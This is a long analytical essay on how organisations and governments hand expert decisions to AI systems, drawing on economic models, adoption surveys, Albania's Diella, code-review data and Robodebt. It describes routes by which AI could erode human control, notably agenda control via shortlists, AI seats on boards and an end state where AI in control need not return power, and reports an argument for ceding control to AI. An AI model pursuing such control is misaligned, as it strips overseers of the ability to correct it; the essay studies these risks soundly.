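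The story of the aliens shows that freedom from domination can't outweigh everything, but it justifies much less control than people have over their pets. The AI in the story steps in to prevent an atrocity against others and might leave people to run their own affairs the rest of the time. Parents, too, normally expect their power to end when the child grows up, and Luck acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not. The comparison with God has a further difficulty, because Luck's God is good by definition, whereas people would have to find out whether an AI system was good. They would have to do this after handing over much of the expert work needed to judge it. Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people.

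Both philosophers ask what would be good for humans. In a 30 January 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum about the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett asked whether gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The industrial revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence, and few people now think that was bad. An aristocrat could have less influence than his grandfather and still live better, and a great many people who were not aristocrats gained.

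The case depends on whether AI systems' gains matter morally. In another post on the forum, Barnett says that even AI systems with values unlike ours will probably be conscious and share human social and moral concepts. He would be happy to give them some control of the future, as he would with human children who don't share his exact values. From an impartial perspective, he finds the preference for "human values" over "AI values" largely arbitrary. If he is right about consciousness, it is hard to justify humans keeping all control for ever merely because they are human. But if AI systems are not conscious, people would have lost influence to systems that experience nothing, and the comparison with tenants and factory workers would fail.

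Aristocrats who lost their power over other people became ordinary citizens, with courts they could turn to and neighbours of about their own abilities. Sparrow would have no reason to object to that, since it left fewer people at the mercy of others. A peaceful handover to AI systems could be similar if people kept rights and property that they could defend. Each person is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, and the law protects most people in rich democracies fairly well. But the police and judges who apply it are humans who need the same protection, whereas chimpanzees could not have made humans keep even a fair treaty over the forest.

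Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for a partial handover that leaves people able to contest what happens to them, and weaker for one that nobody can undo. If people keep control for now and later find good evidence that AI systems are conscious, they can share control then, although the systems may have suffered in the meantime. If control is given up first and the evidence later suggests that the systems are not conscious, people may be unable to get it back.

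## Why do organisations give expert work to AI systems, and how far have they gone?

Organisations give expert work to AI systems for ordinary reasons, such as a tight budget or a long queue of applications. How much control they give up depends on which tasks they hand over. In the licensing office, software assists a caseworker when it finds the last three inspection reports on a care home. It drafts when it writes the letter to the owner, and it recommends when it proposes a refusal that she can accept or reject. It makes the final decision if the letter goes out without anyone approving it. Surveys usually count all of this as using AI, so a rise in reported use may reflect faster file searches or more decisions that no person reviews.

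### The pressures to delegate

A caseworker costs her employer more than her salary. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human labour comes with social security contributions, income tax, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. Suppose a public office would pay €40,000 a year for either a caseworker or the software that replaces her, but contributions bring the caseworker's cost to €50,000. The office saves €10,000 by switching, even though the software costs as much as her salary. Another public budget loses the €10,000 in contributions.

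However, AI systems can be expensive to run. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that operating costs had limited the use of AI at about a fifth of respondents' organisations. Suppliers charge by the token, a small unit of text. The price per token has fallen, but organisations' use of tokens has grown even faster.

When AI speeds up part of a process, organisations come under pressure to speed up the steps people still do. A restaurant owner who waits six weeks for a licence pays rent on an empty dining room. If software drafts the decision in a minute and the draft then waits two days for a signature, that wait is almost all of the delay. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, found many of them using AI to clear bottlenecks, where simple tasks pile up and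 keep staff from more valuable work. A human check can easily look like one of those simple tasks, especially if the person who signs rarely changes anything.

An experienced inspector takes years to train and can visit only one kitchen at a time. Kulveit and colleagues note that an organisation can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing. Some companies in the MIT study were already trying to copy their experts in a limited way. The investment firm MFS used to ask specialists across the business to help answer questionnaires from possible clients. It explored a tool that drafts the answers from text the firm has already approved, in effect predicting what the specialists would say. Copying also spreads mistakes. Different inspectors tend to overlook different things, so a second visit often catches what the first one missed. A second visit is less useful when copies of the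 same system do both inspections, because they are likely to miss the same things.

Managers also find it easier to defend a choice that improves a number. The licensing office can count how long applicants wait, how many appeals it loses and how many people fall ill after eating in restaurants it approved. It doesn't count the afternoon an inspector spent showing a café owner how to store chicken. If the software does better on everything the office counts, a director who keeps the inspectors has to explain why. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) quotes a projection that by 2029 AI could reach success rates of 80 to 95 per cent, at a "minimally sufficient quality level", on most of the tasks the researchers studied. That level may be enough for a manager who is mainly trying to clear a queue, but too low for one deciding where frail people will live.

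Competition can push organisations to replace people with AI even when their leaders don't want to. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* imagines the head of a hammer company who has known her workers' families for years. A competitor replaces its staff with robots and AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Customers want the cheapest hammer, so she dismisses all her workers to stay in business. The article applies the same reasoning to war, where an army that waits for human decisions may be slower than an enemy that doesn't.

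Expecting AI to replace experts can itself reduce the supply of experts. Armstrong and Shah recall that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned medical schools to stop training radiologists. A school that took this advice would produce fewer radiologists even if he was wrong about AI, and hospitals would then have more reason to buy AI software. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment and expect it to reinforce itself.

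It is harder to show that this has begun. Firms are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do, but AI may not be the main cause. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for these entry-level jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Nearly half of a 16 per cent decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his co-authors doubt that companies could have automated hundreds of thousands of jobs so quickly, and think higher interest rates and cuts at large technology companies are more likely causes. Their argument from timing is strong for the first half of the decline but weaker for the second, when AI systems were better and more firms had them.

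### A worked example of competition

Two groups of firms start out the same size. One keeps a person who approves every important decision and grows by 5 per cent a year. The other drops human approval and grows by 10 per cent. After $t$ years, the faster group's share of the combined total is

$$s(t) = \frac{1.10^t}{1.10^t + 1.05^t}$$

This gives the faster firms about 72 per cent of the industry after 20 years and 91 per cent after 50. The slower firms also grow, to more than eleven times their original size after 50 years. Their managers may feel that things have gone well, even though they run only about a tenth of the industry.

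The numbers are invented, and the result depends most on the assumption that the faster group's advantage lasts for half a century. If dropping approval saved money only once, so that these firms grew faster for five years and then fell back to 5 per cent growth, their share would settle at about 56 per cent. The example also assumes that dropping approval accounts for the whole difference in growth and that the approvers would never have prevented an expensive mistake.

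The example also assumes that no firm drops human approval. But the slower firms could copy the faster ones, as the head of the hammer company does. Human approval might then disappear within a few years, even while each group kept half the market. So market shares don't measure how quickly people stop making the decisions, and the example may understate that speed.

A law could close the gap by requiring human approval at every firm. Both groups would then grow at 5 per cent and stay equal, unless the faster firms moved abroad or found a way around the rule.

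Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, would work more gradually. If claims over the faster group's extra mistakes cut its growth from 10 per cent to 7, it would need 50 years rather than 20 to reach 72 per cent. If they cut its growth by the full five points, it would gain no advantage from dropping approval. Liability works best for frequent, moderate harms, since a firm can't pay out more than it and its insurers have, and a company that risks one enormous accident may grow quickly for years before it faces a claim.

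A step that only people can perform would limit growth even without a law. Suppose approving a care home takes ten days, including four for a visit during which an inspector talks to residents. Even if software cut the other six days to nothing, the office could handle each case at most 2.5 times as fast. To approve more homes after that, it would need more inspectors, just like a rival that kept human approval. This limit would hold only while residents, courts or the work itself required a human visitor, and a company that could save four days on every case would have a strong reason to look for a substitute.

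Current evidence doesn't show that removing people gives organisations an advantage close to five points a year. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37 per cent of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Only about 6 per cent credited AI with at least 5 per cent of those earnings and also described its value as significant. This group was more likely than the rest to have worked out when a person needs to check a model's output. That is a correlation from 92 respondents judging their own organisations, but it fits poorly with the idea that firms gain by dropping human checks. They might instead be gaining by deciding better when people should check the output.

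Managers also seem to have more choice than the hammer story suggests. Armstrong and Shah found large differences in how companies used similar tools, and they object to descriptions of AI as a hurricane that firms can only prepare for. But they mostly studied large companies, which can often afford to experiment. A small firm with thin margins is in a position closer to the hammer company's.

### What firms have handed over

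About 18 per cent of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau survey data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the figure between 17 and 20 per cent from mid-December to early May. Between 20 and 23 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months.

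Older figures from the same survey aren't comparable. As the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, but in November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function. The reported share was around 9 per cent in mid-2025, and part of the rise to 18 per cent comes from the new wording.

A supplement to the survey gives a better idea of how firms use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 businesses, roughly a tenth of those the bureau asked. The most common task for generative AI was writing or editing, which 85 per cent reported. Half reported searching for information or technical help. Two-thirds of the firms used AI only to help people with tasks they already did. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a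 small number.

The survey also found that 45 per cent of AI-using firms used it in strategy and business development, which seems much closer to the decisions that govern other decisions. That figure would include both a manager who asks for a summary of a competitor's annual report and one who lets a system choose which factory to close, and the difference between them matters more for control than the percentage does.

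Surveys of firms can also miss work that people already give to AI. Allen reports that about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, more than twice the share of firms using AI. The gap probably exists partly because large firms, which are more likely to use AI, employ so many people. But Bonney and colleagues also found that workers may use AI where the firm has not adopted it. For example, a caseworker could paste a file into a chatbot and sign what comes back, while her director honestly tells the Census Bureau that the office doesn't use AI.

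Large organisations appear to be moving beyond chatbots. In McKinsey's survey, 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. Agents were much rarer within any single function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists McKinsey's figures for all respondents, which range from 12 per cent in IT to 3 per cent in manufacturing.

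These figures include both agents that only collect the documents for a loan and agents that grant the loan. The rise from 27 to 40 per cent is therefore good evidence that large firms are trusting software with longer stretches of work, but poor evidence about who makes the final decision.

So far, few organisations report having fewer staff because of AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14 per cent said it had, although 39 per cent expected reductions in the following year. Bonney and colleagues found reductions at only 2 per cent of firms. McKinsey's sample contains far more large organisations, which may explain much of the difference between 14 and 2 per cent.

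In the Census study, firms that had built AI into more of their business functions, or invested in changing their operations around it, tended to have falling employment. After accounting for those factors, the researchers found no such association with workers' use of AI for individual tasks. AI may not have caused the job losses, since a firm cutting costs may reorganise and reduce its staff at the same time. But the findings fit the idea that an organisation has to rebuild a process around AI before it can replace the people doing it, and most have not yet done that.

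In Armstrong and Shah's interviews with large employers, people's work in such processes moved from carrying out a task to supervising it. An insurance agent who used to search manuals and judge a property's risk would instead review the system's assessment. Some customer service staff now watch a bot talk to the customer. The researchers compare this with machinists, who once operated a mill by hand and later oversaw one that followed a computer program.

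Most of the listed uses produce a draft or an answer for a person to use. Some systems reply directly to routine questions from employees or customers and pass harder ones to a person. One technology company used a language model to sort incoming questions but didn't let it write the replies, because nobody could predict exactly what it would say. Instead, an older kind of software sent a fixed reply for each type of question. Because the company wanted reliability, people still decided the final wording, at least as long as they wrote the fixed replies.

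AI agents appeared late in the research. Armstrong and Shah give the example of an agent that might quote an insurance price as soon as an application arrived, and in most cases that quote would be the final decision. They see agents as an incremental step from earlier office software and think people will remain important wherever the stakes are high and there are several ways to proceed. They base this on the first three years of experiments, when the tools were weaker than they are now. The researchers also found that the tools had no consistent effect on how much skill jobs require. Some let a beginner do an expert's work, while others required as much expertise as before from the person checking them.

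### What governments have handed over

A licensing office can't lose customers to a cheaper competitor, so the growth example applies to government only indirectly, through rivalry between states. Budgets and queues still give governments reasons to adopt AI. Many official tools only help with paperwork. TechRound describes Consult, a British system that analysed public responses to proposed Scottish rules on cosmetic treatments, and Albert, a French system that helps officials answer questions and transcribes hearings. Both tools assist officials, but a minister who reads Consult's summary instead of four thousand letters depends on it to include any unusual objection.

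Albania has gone furthest, at least in appearance. On 11 September 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, unveiled an AI system called Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence, responsible for overseeing public procurement, according to the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025). Officials present Diella as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. Rama said ministries would gradually hand responsibility for awarding public contracts to the system, according to Firstpost. He wanted to prevent favouritism and political interference.

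Reducing corruption is a different motive from saving money. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* links the appointment to Albania's hope of joining the European Union by 2030, which requires it to reduce corruption. People who distrust their officials may welcome a machine that takes away those officials' discretion, but officials also need that discretion to refuse improper orders.

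Diella's reported work is more modest than its title. DESIblitz, a news site, reports that the system helps procurement officials draft the terms of a tender, set the criteria for who may bid, fix the maximum price and check the documents that bidders submit. A human expert signs off on its recommendations each time, so if the report is right, people make the final decision. Outsiders can't easily confirm this. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* points out that the government had not published details of how the software would work. AlgorithmWatch thought it likely that the system would at least partly decide which bids won.

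Even the modest version could matter a great deal. Suppose a draft tender requires ten years' experience of building one type of bridge, and only one local company has it. No other local company can qualify, so the outcome is largely settled before any bids arrive, whoever formally chooses the winner. Whether the expert's signature protects against this depends on how closely the expert reads the draft.

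Before its promotion, Diella was a chatbot on the government's website for public services. DESIblitz reports that it issued more than 36,000 official documents in nearly a million interactions. If officials didn't review each document first, Diella may have been given more autonomy there than anywhere in the procurement plan. But issuing a certificate from an existing register requires little judgement, so people probably gave up little control over anything important.

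The licensing director kept her post while software took over her work. Diella, by contrast, has the title of minister, but officials apparently still make the decisions. By November 2026 the system was presenting a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The video is no evidence that the system designed the reform or could have stopped it.

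The timetable for real use is also unclear. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated announcement from the Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. This suggests that much of the promised system was still a plan when she spoke.

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that built Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The allegation is unproven, but it exposes a gap in the case for an incorruptible minister, because the people who write the software's instructions and maintain its records might have personal ties to bidders even if the software has none.

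Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him saying that the two will have "much greater control over the process". He also promised that anyone with concerns could follow the process and check it by hand. That promise is useful to a losing bidder only if the published file includes the reasons for the decision and the bidder still employs someone who can judge them.

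## How can people keep the office and lose the decision?

*Bureaucracy*, by the German sociologist Max Weber, published shortly after his death in 1920, compares a minister facing a department's trained officials to an amateur facing experts. The minister can overrule the officials, but they have read the files and know which of last year's promises the budget can't pay for. Weber thought professional officials had displaced the local notables who used to govern as a sideline because the professionals were faster and more precise. For complicated work, they were often cheaper than even unpaid amateurs, who caused delays and mistakes. A director today could give much the same reasons for replacing her caseworkers with software.

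People in charge have therefore long known less than their staff, yet many departments still do roughly what their ministers want. If knowing less were enough to lose control, the licensing director would have lost it to her forty caseworkers long before she bought any software. Only some superiors who sign what others have decided get the results they wanted, so something besides knowledge must make the difference.

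### A boss who knows less than her staff

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) turned Weber's observation into an economic model. They distinguish formal authority from real authority, by which they mean effective control over a decision. In the model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. At least one project would be very bad for the superior, so she won't pick one blindly.

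In the licensing office, the projects might be different ways of dealing with care homes that have failed an inspection. The director finds out what each option would do with probability $E$, and the subordinate finds out with probability $e$. If she knows, she picks her own favourite whatever he recommends. If only he knows, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because his choice is a better bet than a guess. If neither knows, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore really decides in a share of cases equal to

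$$(1 - E)\,e$$

Suppose the subordinate is software that understands the options in 99 per cent of cases, so $e = 0.99$, and the director has time to understand one case in twenty, so $E = 0.05$. The software then decides $0.95 \times 0.99$, or about 94 per cent, of cases. The director decides 5 per cent, and in the remaining 1 per cent neither knows enough to act. She signs every decision and could refuse any of them. But accepting the software's recommendation is her best choice given what she knows, so she isn't being lazy or gullible when she does.

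Whether she gets good results depends on how far the two want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence. Let $B$ be the benefit she gets from her own favourite project, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of it that she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead. Before subtracting the cost of her time, her expected benefit is

$$E B + (1 - E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

The table compares an office of human caseworkers with the office after the software arrives. The numbers are invented.

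| | Caseworkers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Director understands the options ($E$) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Subordinate understands them ($e$) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Share of cases the subordinate decides | 40% | 94% |
| Director's benefit if $\alpha = 0.9$ | 86% of $B$ | 90% of $B$ |
| Director's benefit if $\alpha = 0.3$ | 62% of $B$ | 33% of $B$ |

When congruence is high, the director gets slightly better results with the software, although she now decides a tenth as often. If congruence drops to 0.3, perhaps because the supplier has retrained the system to please a larger customer, her results collapse. They would have fallen much less in the old office, because she made half the decisions herself. With these numbers, the software is the better choice only while $\alpha$ stays above about 0.83. As long as it does, a director who judged the change by its results would see an improvement and have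 no reason to think she had become more exposed to a drop in congruence.

The same calculation applies to a minister with a brilliant deputy. Aghion and Tirole note that superiors can raise congruence, the degree to which a subordinate's preferences match their own, through recruitment, training and career design. Developers try to do something similar when they train an AI system. Aghion and Tirole's model takes congruence as given, so it doesn't show whether developers succeed.

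The model also explains why a sensible director would check less as the software improved. The benefit of becoming slightly more likely to understand a case is proportional to $(1 - e\alpha)B$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, this is $0.28B$ for the caseworkers and $0.11B$ for the software, so an hour spent checking is worth less than half as much as before. That reasoning is sound if she is right about $\alpha$. But she would learn about $\alpha$ largely by checking, so the less she checked, the longer she would take to notice that the software's recommendations had drifted from what she wanted.

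Aghion and Tirole give a further reason for superiors not to interfere: people investigate less when their boss is likely to overrule them. A boss can therefore sometimes gain from being too busy to interfere, or from giving up the right to decide altogether. This probably applies much less to software. The director can reject a licensing system's draft without making it read the next file less carefully. In this respect, AI systems should be easier to keep under control than ambitious deputies.

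An uninformed superior can also use her formal authority to get information. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify at once, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. If the subordinate can prove that his proposal isn't the disastrous one, the superior can refuse to sign until he does. The director could demand a care home's staffing records before approving the home, but she couldn't demand proof of the software's opinion that the new manager is unlikely to neglect the residents, because no document would settle it.

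The director could also find another source of information. Weber describes how the Persian government, to strengthen central control, had its telegraph officials bypass the local authorities and report everything that happened in the provinces directly to the Shah. Anyone could also complain to him by telegraph. The Shah only needed people who would tell him when something was wrong, even if he understood provincial administration less well than his governors did. The director could get much the same help from one inspector who visits a few care homes a month and reports only to her. A second copy of the licensing system would be a poor substitute because it would share the first one's mistakes.

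Aghion and Tirole also observe that outside examiners who get involved only when the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. Overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority without any change to a contract or statute, and an office faces both when it adopts software to handle twice as many applications twice as fast.

### Votes, seats and shortlists

Boards, juries and cabinets make many of the most important decisions, and a model with one boss and one subordinate describes them poorly. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) instead use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their central concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who settle the outcome if they all agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any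 one member would stop it being decisive.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI could reduce people's collective influence. Organisations might remove people from deciding roles (disenfranchisement), AI systems might gain decision-making power of their own (enfranchisement), or AI systems might gain power over which options reach the people who decide (agenda control).

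Suppose a board of five members decides licensing policy by majority vote. Any three members can decide a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The next table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems replace people on the board.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

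The board always has ten minimal coalitions of three members each, so a researcher who tracked only their number and size would miss the large change in their composition as AI systems take seats. The number of coalitions made up only of people drops most with the first AI seat, from ten to four, even though people still have a majority of four to one. With two AI seats, people still have a majority, but they can settle a question without AI support only if all three agree.

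The table shows which coalitions could win, but not which ones are likely to form. If the AI members are copies of the same system, they will probably vote together. If each human member were equally likely to vote either way, a single AI member would be on the winning side about 69 per cent of the time, like any other member. Two AI members voting as a bloc would win 87.5 per cent of the time, because they would lose only when all three humans opposed them. Three would always win. But people don't vote at random, and three human members who distrusted the bloc could outvote two AI members every time.

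Few boards are likely to give software a formal vote soon, but it can control the agenda without one. Say the board has five human members and must choose one of 40 sites for a new care home. Nobody has time to study them all, so software draws up a shortlist of three. The members still debate and vote freely, and every coalition in the first row of the table is intact, but the software has already eliminated 37 of the sites.

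The harm this does to the board depends again on congruence. Suppose the members would all rank the 40 sites the same way if they studied them. Software with the same ranking would include their first choice. If its ranking were unrelated to theirs, the best site on the shortlist would on average be about their tenth choice. Software with the opposite ranking could offer them their 38th, 39th and 40th choices, and they would pick the 38th. In an interview published by RAND, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the options the AI has excluded.

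Human officials have always drawn up shortlists, and a board that suspects its staff of favouritism can ask for a random selection of the rejected sites, let each member add one, or get a second shortlist from someone else. If both sources ignored the board's preferences and named six different sites between them, the best of the six would on average be about the board's sixth choice, compared with its tenth from a single shortlist. These remedies work only if the second source is independent and somebody on the board can tell a good site from a bad one.

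Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is an extreme concentration of power, but it doesn't require AI. If members of the licensing board retired and nobody replaced them, the last remaining member would be such a coalition. The licensing director, who decides alone by law, arguably already is one within her own office. Whether people have lost power to machines therefore depends on who or what makes up the coalition.

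The mathematics also doesn't imply that the end state is permanent. In the interview, Boudreaux gives separate reasons for expecting it to last: AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. These are empirical claims that would need their own evidence.

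A larger difficulty is that someone has to decide who counts as a member before counting coalitions. A board member who always votes as the software recommends still holds a human seat, so a count based on seats would record five people in charge. Counting her as part of the software's coalition would require knowing why she votes as she does. The model gives researchers a way to describe a shift in power, but a board's formal rules don't contain this information, which they need most. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations. A low rate could mean that nobody reads the recommendations, or that people read them carefully and find that they are usually right.

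### What people do when they approve a machine's work

An experimenter can separate the two possibilities by giving people a recommendation that other evidence contradicts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation anyway. Researchers tested for it in the Netherlands with decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with evidence that contradicted it. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed that a human expert had. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

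The researchers found no automation bias in a second experiment either, but participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. In a third experiment, with more than 1,300 civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor this difference by ethnicity. They suspected that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

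These results cast doubt on the popular view that officials obey whatever a computer tells them. They are easier to reconcile with Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a superior accepts advice from anyone better informed, human or not. The researchers compared deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert, so they could have missed a tendency to defer too much to both.

Police officers were also selective. *'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment in which Dutch officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuitive judgement, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. This offers some reassurance that officers won't follow a faulty system blindly, but it also suggests that a fair system may not correct any prejudices they have.

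An officer can only reject advice that conflicts with her judgement if she has formed one. The participants in these experiments had one case in front of them and time to think about it. A caseworker with 200 drafts to sign before lunch may have no view about most of them, even if she would have been properly sceptical about any one of them in a laboratory.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to approval at a mid-sized software company when the volume of work rose. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April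 2026.

The company roughly reached its target after ten months. Among the 564 developers with enough months of activity to analyse, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Part of the rise reflects trends that affected everyone at the company. When He and colleagues compared each developer only with other developers in the same month, they estimated the gain associated with AI at about 1.5 times.

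The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a substantive review, which He and colleagues define as one with a written comment from a person, fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

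People were probably reviewing more pull requests after the mandate, even though the percentage they reviewed fell. Before the mandate, about 39 of every 100 pull requests got a substantive human review. If the percentages and the growth in volume refer to roughly the same months, there were about 310 pull requests by April 2026 for every 100 before, and about 65 of them got a substantive review. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The reviewers couldn't keep up, and the company responded by letting more code through without human review.

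Reviewers did not seem to be more lenient with AI-written code either. Comparing changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests were no less likely to get a human review. After the mandate, these pull requests also received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. This looks much more like overload than automation bias, and training people to be more sceptical of AI would do little to reduce overload.

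The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against a slower one, since their measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to whether the code will be easy to maintain. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the company may be like the software office in the table, with good results and less human knowledge of how it gets them. This is also only one company, unusually enthusiastic and with an unlimited budget for AI tools, so its results may not be typical. It can reverse a bad code change in minutes, while a family that has moved a grandmother out of a care home can't get her old room back so easily.

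Reviewers have also begun to use AI to decide what to look at. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers, nearly all of whom had some experience using AI in reviews. A quarter used it to choose which changes within a pull request deserved their attention, and 13 per cent used it to choose between pull requests. The developers still approve the code, but software has influenced which parts of it they read, which is a small and voluntary form of agenda control. Still, 89 per cent said they checked whether AI comments on the code they were reviewing were valid. The study's interviews suggest that a growing backlog of pull requests leads people to adopt AI for reviewing, but the survey doesn't support the idea that adopting it makes the backlog manageable.

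Some researchers at the companies that build the most advanced AI have gone further. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more and that his colleagues were quickly becoming more dependent on the models "even to perceive the world." These remarks are anecdotes and don't show how common the habit is. When the AI company Anthropic measures automation, it counts its AI system, Claude, as leading a task if Claude completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can do all of that without understanding the work.

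Accountability may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But a reviewer who feels accountable still has limited time. If she takes twice as long over each change while the number of changes triples, the queue grows or somebody else approves the rest.

### Robodebt

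Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients based on a calculation that the law did not allow. The scheme became known as Robodebt. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on it in July 2023.

A person's entitlement to the main benefits depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office generally held annual income figures. The welfare department had long compared these figures with recipients' own reports to find people who might have understated their earnings. When the two disagreed, a compliance officer would investigate and could ask the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department instead told the recipient to explain the difference, eventually through an online system. If the recipient didn't provide fortnightly figures, the software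 usually spread the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging spreads her income over all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights she was out of work. To clear herself, she may have to find payslips from several years ago, possibly from an employer that has since closed.

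A compliance officer who phoned the employer would have found the explanation in a few minutes. Removing that step let the department go from about 20,000 cases a year to about 20,000 a week. It also shifted the checking from trained officials to the people they suspected, many of whom were poor, ill or hard to reach.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the legislation. The commission found that when the proposal went to cabinet in 2015, cabinet was not properly told what it involved or warned that it needed a change in the law. Compliance officers objected once they saw the results, and one of them, Colleen Taylor, took her concerns to the head of her department. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that debts based only on averaging had no legal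 basis. The department did not appeal, which kept the question away from the higher courts, and it continued to use the method for everyone else.

In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful. It stopped relying on averaging alone that month. The Federal Court judge who approved the settlement of a later class action put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal."

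The department had kept its office but stopped deciding most individual cases. The law still required it to establish that each person owed the money, but a formula produced the figure, and often no official had considered whether it was right. Its position was similar to that of the licensing director who signs what the software drafts, except that many of the Robodebt notices were unsigned.

Ministers and senior officials, however, had not lost control. They wanted savings, chose a method expected to produce them, and could have ended it at any time in those four years. When they decided to stop, the software did not prevent them. Replacing compliance officers made orders from above easier to carry out, because an officer who thought a debt was wrong could no longer delay it with a phone call. So Robodebt is poor evidence that machines take power from governments, and better evidence that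 replacing staff with software can shift power from junior officials and claimants to ministers and senior officials.

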